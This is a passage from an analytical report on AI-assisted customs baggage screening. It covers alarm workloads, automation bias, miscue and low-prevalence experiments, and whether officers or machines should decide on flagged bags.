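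More specific alerts can get a much better response. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes affect how the body breaks down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of them. The rate stayed between 34% and 40% each year from 2020 to 2024, with no significant trend, so these doctors did not gradually stop responding.

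In the study, doctors were also far more likely to override a warning if the patient had taken such a painkiller before. They overrode 60% of the warnings for these patients, but only about 4% of the rest. They may have reasoned that a patient who had already tolerated the drug could take it again. That looks more like judgement than fatigue, though the counts do not show whether the doctors were right.

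An override can also be sensible caution. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In nearly 9 in 10 of these overrides, they chose a reason such as repeating the measurement, reviewing the chart or talking to the patient. A customs officer who questions the traveller before deciding is doing much the same, and the system should not record that as ignoring the alarm.

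An alert can be accurate but irrelevant. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most alerts in one hospital system were appropriate in content, but many did not matter for the particular patient. Customs has the same problem when a scanner correctly recognises cigarettes but the traveller is within the duty-free allowance. A rule that estimates the quantity might remove that alarm, but a better detector won't.

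The number of alerts seems to matter too. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a study in British hospitals in which nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than nurses with fewer than 10. The nurses reported this themselves, at one point in time, so the alerts may not have been the cause. Busy wards could both produce more alerts and tire nurses out.

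Customs should not use hospital override rates as targets. Doctors know their patients, can usually change a prescription later and often receive alerts about drugs they chose deliberately. Customs officers see a stranger for a few seconds and can't get a bag back once it has left the airport.

### An alarm budget for a baggage hall

Overload is the easiest cause to predict, because customs can compare the work that alarms create with the time officers have:

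officers needed = bags per hour × alarm rate × minutes per inspection ÷ 60

Suppose 600 bags arrive per hour, the system flags 7.3% of them as in the earlier example, and an inspection takes 5 minutes. Inspecting those 44 bags per hour would take 3.7 officers. If three are on duty, they can inspect 36 bags per hour, so the queue grows by 8 bags every hour.

Three officers could just keep up with an alarm rate of 6% if alarms came at regular intervals and every inspection took exactly 5 minutes. In practice, alarms come irregularly and inspection times vary. Officers are sometimes idle, and they can't use that time to inspect bags that arrive later in a rush. The table below gives the average wait before an inspection, from a standard queueing formula that assumes random arrivals and widely varying inspection times.

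| Alarm rate | Alarms per hour | Share of officers' time needed | Average wait | Loaded bags flagged, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 22 | 60% | 1.5 minutes | 31 |
| 4.8% | 29 | 80% | 5 minutes | 34 |
| 5.7% | 34 | 95% | 30 minutes | 35 |
| 7.3% | 44 | 122% | Keeps growing | 38 |

The last column assumes that customs changes only the threshold of the same detector (a d′ of 2.15). The lowest threshold these three officers can sustain probably flags about 4.8% of bags, and travellers then wait 5 minutes on average. A threshold that flags 5.7% catches one more loaded bag per 10,000 bags, but the average wait rises to half an hour. Few officers would hold travellers that long over a 6% chance that a bag is loaded, so they would start letting people through without inspection.

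A daily average can hide periods when alarms come in faster than officers can open bags. A flight that delivers 200 bags in 20 minutes produces about 15 alarms at the 7.3% rate, while three officers can open 12 bags in that time. They can catch up before the next flight, but if three flights land together, they face 44 alarms in 20 minutes.

Looking at the image before searching a bag reduces officers' workload. If officers spend 20 seconds on each alarm and dismiss half, the 44 alarms take 15 minutes of looking and 110 minutes of searching per hour. That is 69% of three officers' time, so they can sustain the original threshold. The number of correct alarms they dismiss depends on which half they choose, and the experiment with devices shows how high that number could be.

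Alarms can create a large workload. *Capability Gaps and Secondary Screening* (Merzbacher, 2015) modelled one day of American security screening at a busy international terminal with 25,000 outgoing bags. In the model, the scanners flagged about 8,400 bags. Screeners spent about 20 seconds on each image and cleared half, leaving about 4,200 bags to search. Another 500 were searched for other reasons. Searching all 4,700 bags at 4 minutes each took 313 hours of staff time.

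Newer systems can require far less searching. Airport Improvement (2026) describes CT screening at Punta Gorda airport in Florida, where nearly 95% of checked bags need no additional screening and staff have to handle less than 1%. At that rate, 25,000 bags would need at most 17 hours of searching. The two airports can't be treated as a before-and-after comparison, because alarm rates differ between flights, and Merzbacher notes that international flights have more alarms.

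Even a good formula leaves out how tasks interfere with each other. CASRA's *Science & Security March 2018* gives the example of a screener who has to stop searching bags by hand to test for explosive traces, which may eventually cause a backlog. To account for this, Sterchi and Schwaninger simulated 38,400 hours of checkpoint work in *A first simulation on optimizing EDS for cabin baggage screening regarding throughput* (2016), varying the false alarm rate, screener group and test duration. Their results suggested that a checkpoint could test every flagged bag without slowing the queue if the false alarm rate was around 5%. A customs hall has a different layout and longer searches, so it needs its own simulation.

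### Limits from industrial control rooms

Refineries and power plants have dealt with too many alarms for decades, and their standards set limits on how many each operator should receive. The American standard ISA-18.2 rates about 6 alarms per hour per operator as very likely acceptable and about 12 as the most an operator can manage. The international standard IEC 62682 takes a similar approach. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, rates an average of more than one alarm per minute as very likely unacceptable. More than 10 alarms in 10 minutes for one operator count as an alarm flood.

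In the baggage example, three officers share 44 alarms per hour, or about 15 each, which is over the limit of 12. The three flights that land together would produce 22 alarms in 10 minutes, or about 7 per officer. That is not a flood by the industrial definition, but the three officers could open only 6 bags in that time.

These numbers are a poor basis for a customs limit, though, and the time budget is a better one. A plant operator who gets an alarm has to work out what is wrong with a process that keeps changing, and one fault can set off dozens of related alarms. Flagged suitcases are mostly separate cases, and the work each one creates varies widely. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each image could look at far more than 12 in an hour, but 12 searches of 5 minutes each would fill the hour.

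Under ISA-18.2, an alarm indicates a condition that requires a timely response. A bag that officers are supposed to release does not meet that definition, so the system should not use a sound or flashing light for it, and a quiet amber label is enough.

### What each remedy costs

Several remedies can be compared on the same 10,000 bags, 50 of which contain contraband. At 600 bags per hour, they all arrive in just under 17 hours, and three officers can open 600 of them in that time.

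| Arrangement | Bags opened | Loaded bags found |
|---|---|---|
| 734 alarms, officers open 600 regardless of score | 600 | 31 |
| 734 alarms, officers open the 600 with the highest scores | 600 | 36 |
| Higher threshold, officers open all 480 flagged bags | 480 | 34 |
| Alarm only if a dog also alerts | 58 | 30 |

A higher alarm threshold flags 4 fewer bags containing contraband than the original one. But overloaded officers could not have opened every bag flagged at the original threshold, so with the higher one they find 3 more bags containing contraband and do 120 fewer inspections. The change does little to reduce distrust, because the share of correct alarms rises only from 5% to 7%. If officers have time to check every alarm, they simply find less contraband with the higher threshold.

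Ranking finds the most contraband for a given number of inspections, but kinds of goods that always get low scores might never be inspected. The figure of 36 is the best case because it assumes officers know all the scores in advance, which they can't when bags arrive one after another.

Requiring a second sensor to confirm each alarm before alerting the officer changes the alarm figures most. With the dog from the earlier example as the second sensor, just over half of the alarms would be correct. At about that level, screeners acted on nearly half of alarms. The dog would miss 8 of the 38 loaded bags that the scanner flagged, but the bags it clears have a risk of about 1%, below the break-even probability, so officers should not open them anyway. The dog would have to sniff 734 bags, which would take about 6 hours at half a minute each. If sausage fools both the dog and the scanner, there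 would be 169 alarms instead of 58 for the same 30 finds. CustomAI, an EU-funded project, plans a similar sequence for cargo inspections. According to CORDIS, its vapour detectors and X-ray scanners examine only the items that an earlier risk analysis has selected.

Adding a detector without such a check can have the opposite effect. Merzbacher warns that when checked bags are searched for homemade explosives, toiletries set off new alarms, which the next stage of screening may be badly equipped to resolve. Customs could face the same problem each time it adds a new type of goods to the system's list.

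**Merging duplicate alarms** leads to almost no additional missed contraband if the software does it carefully. In the earlier example, two programs read the same scan and often agree. Separately, they would send officers about 1,470 messages for some 1,020 bags. Sending one message per bag removes about 450 interruptions, although officers still have more flagged bags than with one program. The merged message has to show every location that either program flagged. If it shows only the stack of books that one program flagged, the officer may release the bag without seeing the cigarettes that the other program found.

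Some alarms should not reach the officer. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert, meant for doctors admitting a patient, that also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record. Showing an alarm for exit 2 on the screen at exit 5 would be a similar fault. Staff can find such faults by reviewing the alarms that officers dismiss most often, but this takes time.

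Rotation and breaks help more with tired eyes than with bad alarms. European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image reading for cabin baggage, followed by a 10-minute break or another task. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 29* (2023) reports a four-month field study in which 41 screeners analysed 436,512 images in a separate room. Some could continue for up to an hour but were told to stop when their concentration faded. The hit rate did not fall significantly over time at the average pace of 8.7 images per minute, but it did at 12.

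The screeners said that continuing became difficult after about 40 minutes. Screeners who take a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes spend two-thirds of their time reading images, compared with 80% if they take it after every 40 minutes. Customs can recover some of the lost time by having officers switch between reading images and searching bags. The study measured how many test images screeners detected, so it does not show whether rested officers would respond to alarms or trust a system that is wrong 19 times out of 20.

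**Feedback on finds** can correct an officer's understanding of the system. Airports provide it through threat image projection, which inserts pictures of prohibited items into scans of real bags and tells screeners whether they spotted the items. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this gives screeners frequent feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide.

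If customs inserted contraband into the images of 100 of the 10,000 bags, and the detector flagged 75 of them, officers would see the share of correct alarms rise from 5% to 14%. They would spend time on 75 fictional cases, and the software would have to reveal each test before anyone stopped a traveller. The tests would also make the real alarms seem more reliable than they are, since 95% of those would still be false.

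Real finds give more accurate feedback, but officers learn only about the bags they open. Opening a random sample of the bags they release despite an alarm would show them what they miss. If customs opened 1 in 20 of the 661 flagged bags that officers released in the earlier example, the 33 extra inspections would take nearly 3 hours, and customs could expect to find contraband in one bag. After several weeks, officers would know whether the flagged bags they release are as harmless as they look.

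## When do officers rely too much on the score?

Officers rely too much on the score when they follow the system's output instead of their own check of the evidence, which is called automation bias. For example, an officer sees a frame around a stack of books on the X-ray image, recognises the books, and still opens the suitcase because the screen shows "Higher risk". Researchers call this needless inspection an error of commission. An error of omission occurs when an officer notices an odd shape in a suitcase but wrongly releases it because the system raised no alarm.

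Officers rely too much on the score when they ignore evidence that should change their decision, such as a clear view of the books, or when they don't look for any. Agreeing with the system is not a bias in itself. An officer who can't tell what is inside the frame is right to open a bag whose risk is above the break-even probability.

Officers see many false alarms but almost never learn about a miss, so they will come to doubt the system when it flags a bag and trust it when it doesn't. Wrong releases are therefore probably a greater danger in customs than unnecessary inspections.

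Trusting the system when it raises no alarm can still be reasonable. In the earlier example of 10,000 bags, studying the images of all 9,266 unflagged bags for 20 seconds each would take about 51 hours. At the earlier rate of €20 for a five-minute inspection, that time would cost about €12,400. Intercepting the 12 or 13 loaded bags among them would be worth about €12,500, at €1,000 each, so officers would barely cover the cost even if they spotted every one. Officers more clearly rely too much on the score when they let a missing alarm overrule something they have already noticed.

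### Does the bias affect people doing their own job?

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they knew nothing about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job, and all four studies that found no bias tested experts in this way.

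This is mildly reassuring for customs, because officers judging suitcases are experts doing their own work. But the studies differed in many ways besides their participants. Several that found the bias asked people to predict the future, which is hard for anyone. A frame on an X-ray image can also mislead officers who don't trust the system at all, because it changes where they look.

### The ACXIS trial with customs employees

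One of the few experiments on customs staff tested this kind of frame. It was part of ACXIS, an EU research project on cargo scanning that ran from 2013 to 2017. Sterchi and Visser describe the trial in *Assisted Target Recognition for X-ray Cargo Scanning*. It involved 46 employees of Dutch Customs and 21 of the Swiss customs administration. The results are nearly ten years old, since they also appear in CASRA's *Science & Security March 2017*.

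The participants searched X-ray images of shipping containers for cigarettes, weapons and imitation narcotics, with each container's waybill on the same screen. Four assist functions marked suspicious areas with frames. Three were for detecting one type of these goods each in the freight, and the fourth was for detecting anomalies in the container's structure. The software was still under development, so experts placed the frames by hand. Each function had a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 25%. A quarter of the images showed illicit goods, so a set of 96 images produced about 18 correct alarms and 18 false ones.

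The researchers divided the participants into three groups. One had neither training nor frames, one trained without frames, and one had frames in both training and tests. Training consisted of two 15-minute sessions a week for four months, or eight to nine hours in total for someone who kept to the schedule. Everyone took a test at the start and another at the end.

Training raised the hit rate in both customs services and left the false alarm rate unchanged. The three functions for specific goods raised the hit rate further and helped most with guns, which were small in the images and easy to overlook. They didn't raise the false alarm rate either, although a quarter of the clean images had a frame. Participants would have raised far more false alarms if they had followed the frames blindly, so the trial gives little sign of errors of commission.

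In the test of the fourth function, half of the goods were in the container's structure and half in the freight. Participants with the frames found more of the goods in the structure than those without, but missed more in the freight. Sterchi and Visser suggest that the frames drew attention away from the freight. They don't report how much detection in the freight fell, or whether four months of training reduced the effect.

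Whether customs should accept such a loss depends on how much of the contraband the aid covers. Suppose an aid raises the hit rate by 20 percentage points for the goods on its list and lowers it by 8 points for everything else. If all goods are equally important, the aid helps overall only when its list covers more than 8/28, or about 29%, of the contraband. An aid for one rare kind of contraband could easily do more harm than good, even if it detects that kind very well.

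The trial's main weakness is that each group had only about 22 people, split between two services whose results the researchers analysed separately. The Dutch group without training also consisted of administrative staff, which weakens the evidence for training but not the comparison between people with and without frames. Containers are larger than suitcases, and far fewer than half of the alarms in a baggage hall would be correct. ACXIS still appears to be the closest experiment to the customs task. Dutch Customs' *Automated detection* (2022) reports that the partners lost touch after the project and the service then built its own models, including one that finds pills in envelopes and packages. The model can draw a rectangle on the analyst's screen or send a probability to the risk system. The article includes no new experiment on how officers respond to the models.

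### Frames in the wrong place

A miscue is a frame on a harmless area of a bag that holds a prohibited item elsewhere. The 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, in which screeners found 90% to 93% of the bombs, was designed to measure how miscues affect the search for other items. The researchers tested 112 airport screeners and analysed data from 99, excluding seven with unusually low detection rates and six who did not finish.

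Screeners had 15 seconds for each of 534 colour images, of which 64 showed a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. The detector searched only for explosives. In every group, it drew a frame around 48 of the 64 bombs and raised 32 false alarms. The groups differed only in where the false alarms appeared.

| Group | Wrong alarms on clean bags | Wrong alarms on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
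| False alarms only | 32 | 0 |
| Miscues only | 0 | 32 |
| Both | 16 | 16 |

The two groups with miscues found about 8 percentage points fewer of the knives than the group with false alarms only. The difference was smaller for guns, probably because they are larger and vary less in shape.

Misplaced frames may lower the hit rate by more than 8 points on the bags that have them. Only half of the knife images in the "miscues only" group had a misplaced frame, so if the whole loss came from those images, their hit rate fell by about 16 points. In the group with both kinds of error, only a quarter of the knife images had a misplaced frame, yet the loss was at least as large. Huegli and colleagues suggest that consistent errors are easier to handle, because screeners could learn to keep looking when every wrong frame meant that a gun or knife was somewhere else in the bag, but not when the bag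 might also be clean.

Customs officers would be worse off than either group, because almost all of their wrong frames would be on clean bags. They would learn from experience that there is nothing left to find after they reject a frame.

A more likely explanation than blind trust is that the screeners examined the wrong frame, rightly rejected it, and then searched the rest of the bag less well or stopped too soon. Response times did not differ significantly between the groups, so time spent on the frame may have come out of the time for the rest of the bag. Screeners had to click on the object they considered prohibited, so blind trust would have produced clicks inside the wrong frames. But they acted on wrong alarms far less often than on correct ones, and least often in the "miscues only" group. Huegli and colleagues add that nobody can become complacent about a detector when only 48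 of its 80 alarms are correct.

Eye-tracking could test that explanation. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews fifteen years of such research, which separates what guides people's eyes to an item from whether they recognise it once they look at it. CASRA has run an eye-tracking experiment comparing how long screeners look at threats with and without software that frames knives and guns. It promised to share the findings after analysing the data, but the research article in its *Science & Security Issue 35* (2026), published in July, is about three-dimensional images. Airports are already adopting such framing software. *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, 2026) reports that one product gained European approval in April 2026.

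### Five seconds or ten

Officers in a hurry might rely more on the system. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) tested this with 45 people who had never screened baggage. Participants had either 5 or 10 seconds to look for a gun or knife in a greyscale image. They could see only what was inside a small window that they moved with the mouse, which let the researchers measure how much of each image they searched. In half of the trials, a green or red signal showed the verdict of an aid that was right 85% of the time. The signal applied to the whole bag, and no frame marked any item.

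Halving the time from 10 seconds to 5 reduced correct answers from 90% to 84%. Most of the additional errors were misses, which rose by about 9 percentage points, while false alarms rose by 4. But participants with less time did not follow the aid more. Some earlier experiments found that people depend more on an aid under time pressure, but Rieger and colleagues point out that those experiments used much tighter limits. An officer with only a second or two left may behave more like the people in those experiments.

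With the aid, participants stopped searching clean bags sooner and uncovered less of the image. That was mostly sensible, because the aid missed only 1 weapon in 30, but searching less also leaves less chance of catching a weapon the aid misses.

The aid also led the novices into errors of commission. Judging from the reported averages, it raised their false alarm rate from about 13% to 17% and left their hit rate at about 90%. The false alarm rate of the customs employees in ACXIS did not rise in this way. The two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast fits the pattern that experts doing their own work are harder to mislead. An officer inspecting an unfamiliar kind of goods may respond more like the novices.

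### Why people miss rare items

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it occurs even without automation. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 1 image in 10. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a baggage-screening game for phones, and found that players were very poor at detecting items that hardly ever appeared.

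*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) discusses three possible causes of the effect. People may stop searching sooner, they may need stronger evidence before deciding that an object is a target, or their eyes may be less drawn to objects that resemble one. Any of these would make an officer more likely to accept the absence of an alert, because the officer's own search would also find nothing.

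Contraband is even rarer among the bags a detector passes. In the example, 1 in 200 of all arriving bags contains contraband, but only 1 in 740 unflagged bags does. With a better detector that had a 95% hit rate and the same false alarm rate, that would fall to about 1 in 3,700. Officers would then be least likely to spot the contraband that only they could still catch. Even among flagged bags, the prevalence is 1 in 20, which counts as low in these experiments.

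Some of these misses may be slips rather than failures to see. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that people searching for rare targets often knew a target was present but had answered too quickly. When they could correct their last answer, they caught many of their mistakes. The "Undo" button described earlier would let officers do the same, and it takes time only when someone presses it. It can't help with contraband the officer never noticed.

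### What each remedy costs in time

Officers who are short of time can't adopt every safeguard. The table below uses the earlier example of a baggage hall with three officers, 600 bags per hour and 44 alarms. The durations are assumptions, except for that of the weekly practice, which follows the ACXIS schedule.

| Remedy | Assumed duration | Officer time per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Search the whole image after rejecting a frame | 10 more seconds per flagged bag | 7 minutes |
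| Hide the frame at first | 5 seconds per flagged bag | Up to 4 minutes |
| Judge every bag before the score appears | 5 seconds per bag | 50 minutes |
| Forced pause before releasing a flagged bag | 5 seconds per flagged bag | Up to 4 minutes |
| Regular practice | 30 minutes per officer in a 40-hour week | 2 minutes |
| Detailed briefing about the system | Half an hour, once | None afterwards |

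**Instructions to search the whole image** are the obvious response to miscues. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* recommends them for every alarm, based on the experiment by Huegli and colleagues, but that experiment did not test the instruction. The screeners in it already knew that a frame could be wrong while a gun or knife was elsewhere in the bag, and they had practised on 66 images with feedback, but they still missed more knives. A specific instruction may work better than a general warning, but customs should test it before relying on it.

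To support the instruction, the interface could remove a frame when the officer rejects it and display "Check the rest of the bag". This suggestion is based on the likely cause of the problem. The message would be easy to add, but officers might stop reading it after several hundred clean bags.

**More information about the system** seems to have a limited effect. Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025), in *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, gave 33 screeners either basic or detailed information about software that detects prohibited items. The screeners then took a knowledge test and explained correct and incorrect suggestions the software had made on images. Those given detailed information knew more facts about the software, but they did not explain its suggestions any better or report more trust in it.

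With so few screeners, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The same briefing may also affect people differently. In the group given detailed information, screeners who liked working with technology tended to trust the software more, and those who did not tended to trust it less. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while extracting emissions data from company reports, and their attitude to AI predicted their success better than demographic factors did. A briefing is cheap, but customs can't assume that officers who pass a test on it will recognise a wrong frame.

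**Judging before the score appears** would keep the score from shaping the officer's first impression. But officers who see only flagged bags know that each one has an alarm. To prevent that, customs would have to show them every bag, which would take 50 minutes of officer time per hour and raise the three officers' workload from the earlier 69% to 97%. The average wait was already half an hour at a workload of 95%.

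A less time-consuming version hides only the frame for the first 5 seconds. The officer knows there is an alarm but has to search the whole image before the frame draws attention to one spot. This would address the distraction in ACXIS and the miscue experiment, but not an officer's readiness to believe the alarm. The officer would have spent some of those 5 seconds searching anyway, so the added time should be below 4 minutes.

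The closest evidence on when to give advice comes from medicine. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), clinicians used AI help to mark arousals (brief awakenings) in sleep recordings. When they used transparent AI help as a quality-control step, they often surpassed the AI on the total counts that matter for diagnosis. On individual arousals, clinicians with AI help typically did no better than the AI alone. Some relied on it far more than others, and at least one accepted false detections. Unlike customs officers, the clinicians didn't have to decide before a traveller left, so the result supports the principle of using AI help as a check more than any particular design for customs.

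Making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice can also make people stubborn. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* often kept a wrong first answer when the AI was right. Judging first may therefore stop officers from following some wrong advice but lead them to dismiss some correct alarms. It also records which decisions the advice changed. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) uses this design to compare US military cadets with the general public. Participants decide whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile before and after they see advice, which is sometimes wrong and comes from either an AI or a human analyst. Customs could record both judgements for a small sample of bags without slowing down the rest.

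**Forced pauses**, which make people wait before they can respond, did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect in an experiment that Becker and colleagues cite. Showing people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at also failed to counter the effect, and did not make their search more thorough. Those experiments involved unaided search, so they don't settle whether a pause would make an officer reconsider the system's advice. But an officer who thinks they have finished with the bag may spend the pause looking at the traveller. A pause is also hardest to justify when a flagged bag is seconds from the exit.

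**Practice with frequent targets** has better support. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners searched several sets of images. Prohibited items were rare in every set except the fourth. Screeners detected a larger share of them in that set, and the improvement continued when the items became rare again.

Becker and colleagues tested a similar method on 102 students who looked for a T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 practice displays with feedback raised the hit rate on the ordinary ones, whether the practice came all at once or at intervals. The false alarm rate stayed below 2.2%, although *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts of frequent targets raised false alarms in earlier work. Students also took about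 8% longer on displays without a T.

Two of their other findings limit what customs can expect from practice. It helped mainly with targets that resembled the practised ones, so training on cigarettes is unlikely to help an officer find dried sea cucumbers. The benefit also seemed to come from making targets appear more common, not from the feedback. That impression conflicts with the purpose of a calibrated score, which is one reason to practise in separate sessions, where officers know the images are exercises, though inserted test images have other uses.

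None of these search experiments included a detector, so they can't show whether practice teaches people to handle its errors. ACXIS came closer to testing this. Its participants trained for months with frames that were wrong half the time, and the three functions for specific goods helped them about as much afterwards as before. Staufer and colleagues suggest discussing examples of the software's decisions and practising with the software itself. For customs, such a session should include images with a frame on a harmless object and contraband elsewhere, because officers will almost never find out in ordinary work that they missed something. Training at the border is expanding. CASRA's Issue 34 describes a pilot for Australian biosecurity staff that began in September 2025, but the pilot had no results after its first few weeks.

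**Better images** can make the officer's own check more effective. CASRA's Issue 35 describes a test in which 51 screeners of checked baggage examined 256 images, half of them with a bomb. One group could rotate the bag in three dimensions and view it in slices, while the other saw two fixed views of the same quality. The screeners with three-dimensional images detected bombs better without a significant rise in false alarms, although they had no experience with such images at work. The three-dimensional images were especially useful for cluttered bags, but they took longer to inspect, mainly when a cluttered bag held no bomb. Each additional second per flagged bag would add 44 seconds per hour to the three customs officers' combined workload. An officer who can look behind the framed block is more likely to reject a wrong frame and to see what is next to the block.

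## Which decisions should go to the machine and which to the officer?

Most safeguards against relying too much on the machine's score assume that an officer looks at the X-ray image. Customs could instead decide that some images don't need an officer, or that some alarms always lead to a search, whatever the officer thinks. Researchers call these choices levels of automation, which range from a machine that only advises to one whose output takes effect automatically.

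| Arrangement | Who can cause a miss | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The officer reads every image, with the score as advice | The officer, by overlooking an item or dismissing a correct alarm | The officer can catch what the system missed, but nobody checks the officer |
| The officer resolves alarms on screen | The system, by staying silent, or the officer, by dismissing a correct alarm | A colleague who reviews dismissed alarms, or an officer who also reads unflagged images |
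| Every alarm goes straight to manual inspection | The system, by staying silent, or the officer who searches the bag and overlooks the item | An officer who also reads unflagged images, or a second search |
| The system releases low-risk bags unseen | The system alone | An officer at the exit with other evidence, or a random inspection |

When the machine flags a bag, customs can either have an officer review the image on screen and decide whether to inspect the bag, or send it straight to inspection. With either approach, customs can also release unflagged bags without an officer viewing their images.

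### Should anyone be able to dismiss an alarm?

Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018, *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*) ran two experiments with screeners at two international airports, who differed in experience and in familiarity with automated detectors. They compared screeners who worked without a detector, screeners who could dismiss its alarms on screen, and screeners for whom each alarm was an automated decision.

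Screeners and the machine together detected explosives best when the decision was automated. The false alarm rate was slightly higher, but the researchers considered this acceptable in practice. The detector helped newer screeners find both complete bombs and bare explosives. It helped experienced screeners only with bare explosives, because they were already good at finding complete bombs.

The design of the comparison makes the direction of this result almost certain, because when nobody can dismiss an alarm, all of the detector's correct alarms and false alarms stand. An experiment is needed to show how large the two effects are.

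In the later experiment with bombs in electronic devices, the screeners and the detector together found only about 40% of the bombs when the devices stayed in bags. If every alarm had led to a search and the screeners had read the other images as before, together they would have found about 80%, but the false alarm rate would have risen from about 3.5% to 13%.

Huegli and colleagues therefore advise against on-screen resolution of explosives alarms and recommend examining every flagged bag further, for example by testing it for explosive traces or opening it. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 22* (2019) had recommended that further search only when a screener could not resolve the alarm. At that time, some countries used on-screen resolution and others searched every flagged bag.

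Customs can't simply adopt the stricter advice. In the earlier example, officers who responded to alarms as these screeners did released 661 flagged bags, 20 of them with contraband. Opening those bags would take 55 hours. At €20 per inspection and €1,000 per interception, it would cost about €13,000 and the additional finds would be worth about €20,000. That is worthwhile if customs has the staff, but three officers can't keep up with 44 inspections an hour. Airport security can also follow an alarm with a trace test for explosives, while customs would need a different test for each kind of goods, the closest equivalent for drugs and tobacco being a detector dog.

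### Alarm-only screening

Alarm-only screening combines on-screen alarm resolution with unseen release. A person views the images that software has flagged, and all other bags continue without anyone viewing their images.

Since April 2023, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) has allowed software that detects prohibited items to analyse images of cabin baggage in place of a screener, but only if the images come from explosives detection equipment. A screener must still view every image from an ordinary X-ray machine.

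The rules for flagged bags depend on the type of alarm. If the software flags a possible knife, a screener has to resolve the alarm to their own satisfaction. If the equipment flags possible explosives, staff must screen the bag again by another method. However, if the equipment was installed before July 2023 and is used without the software, screeners may resolve its explosives alarms themselves unless they can't tell what an article is. This division fits the experiments, in which screeners recognised guns and knives much better than explosives.

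The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), a body of European states, runs a shared laboratory testing programme for security equipment. Its list of detection software (ECAC, 2026) has two entries, one for the developer SeeTrue, dated 7 January 2026, and one for Smiths Detection, dated 10 April 2026. Both products meet Standard 1, and the list has no entries for the other two standards for such software.

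According to ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*, each member state's aviation security authority is responsible for approving and certifying equipment, and ECAC's evaluation does neither. Smiths Detection (2026) nevertheless announced the April result as an ECAC certification that clears the way for alarm-only screening. Equipment that passes the evaluation does automatically become eligible for EU approval. Some national authorities had acted earlier, including the Dutch one, which approved Smiths Detection's software in October 2024 (Bielby, 2024, *Netherlands approves Smiths Detection’s automated detection algorithm*).

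The evaluation applies only to the tested configuration, including the software version and tray model. Neither ECAC's list nor the vendor's announcement gives a hit rate or a false alarm rate, so a customs service can't use them to estimate how many items would pass unseen. The standard also concerns items banned from aircraft, not cigarettes or dried seahorses. Customs would need its own standard before it could rely on similar approvals.

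### Does a person with a machine beat the better of the two?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. People often defend keeping an officer in the process by assuming that a person and a machine together must be better than either alone, and these results don't support that assumption. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to make a decision. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so the AI systems in them are now old.

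Newer results mostly fit the same pattern. The used-car buyers did worse than the AI alone, and the clinicians marking sleep recordings typically did no better than their AI on individual arousals. The screeners who looked for recognisable bombs clearly beat their detector, but no group worked without it, so the experiment can't show whether the detector improved their performance.

A little arithmetic explains why better AI makes it harder for people to add anything. Suppose a system is right with probability a, and a person can either follow its yes-or-no answer or reverse it. Reversing a wrong answer gains a correct decision, and reversing a right one loses a correct decision. The person improves on the system only if

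share of wrong answers reversed ÷ share of right answers reversed > a ÷ (1 − a)

If a system is right 75% of the time, people improve on its accuracy only when they reverse its wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they reverse its right ones. The car buyers who saw explanations reversed 37.7% of wrong answers and 25.4% of right ones, a ratio of 1.5. If the system is right 90% of the time, the ratio has to be above nine.

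Dismissing a false alarm saves customs the €20 inspection, but dismissing a correct one loses an interception worth €980 after the cost of the search. With the earlier detector, officers who can open every flagged bag must dismiss false alarms at more than 2.6 times the rate of correct ones for their dismissals to save more money than they lose. The screeners who searched bags with devices inside dismissed 92% of false alarms and 54% of correct ones, a ratio of 1.7. An officer who recognised every false alarm could dismiss up to 38% of correct alarms and still break even.

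### Inspectors against algorithms in Senegal

Laboratory experiments usually give the person and the machine the same image or text, but inspectors in the field may have information that a model isn't given. The best field comparison comes from tax audits in Senegal. Choosing a firm to audit is much like choosing a bag to open.

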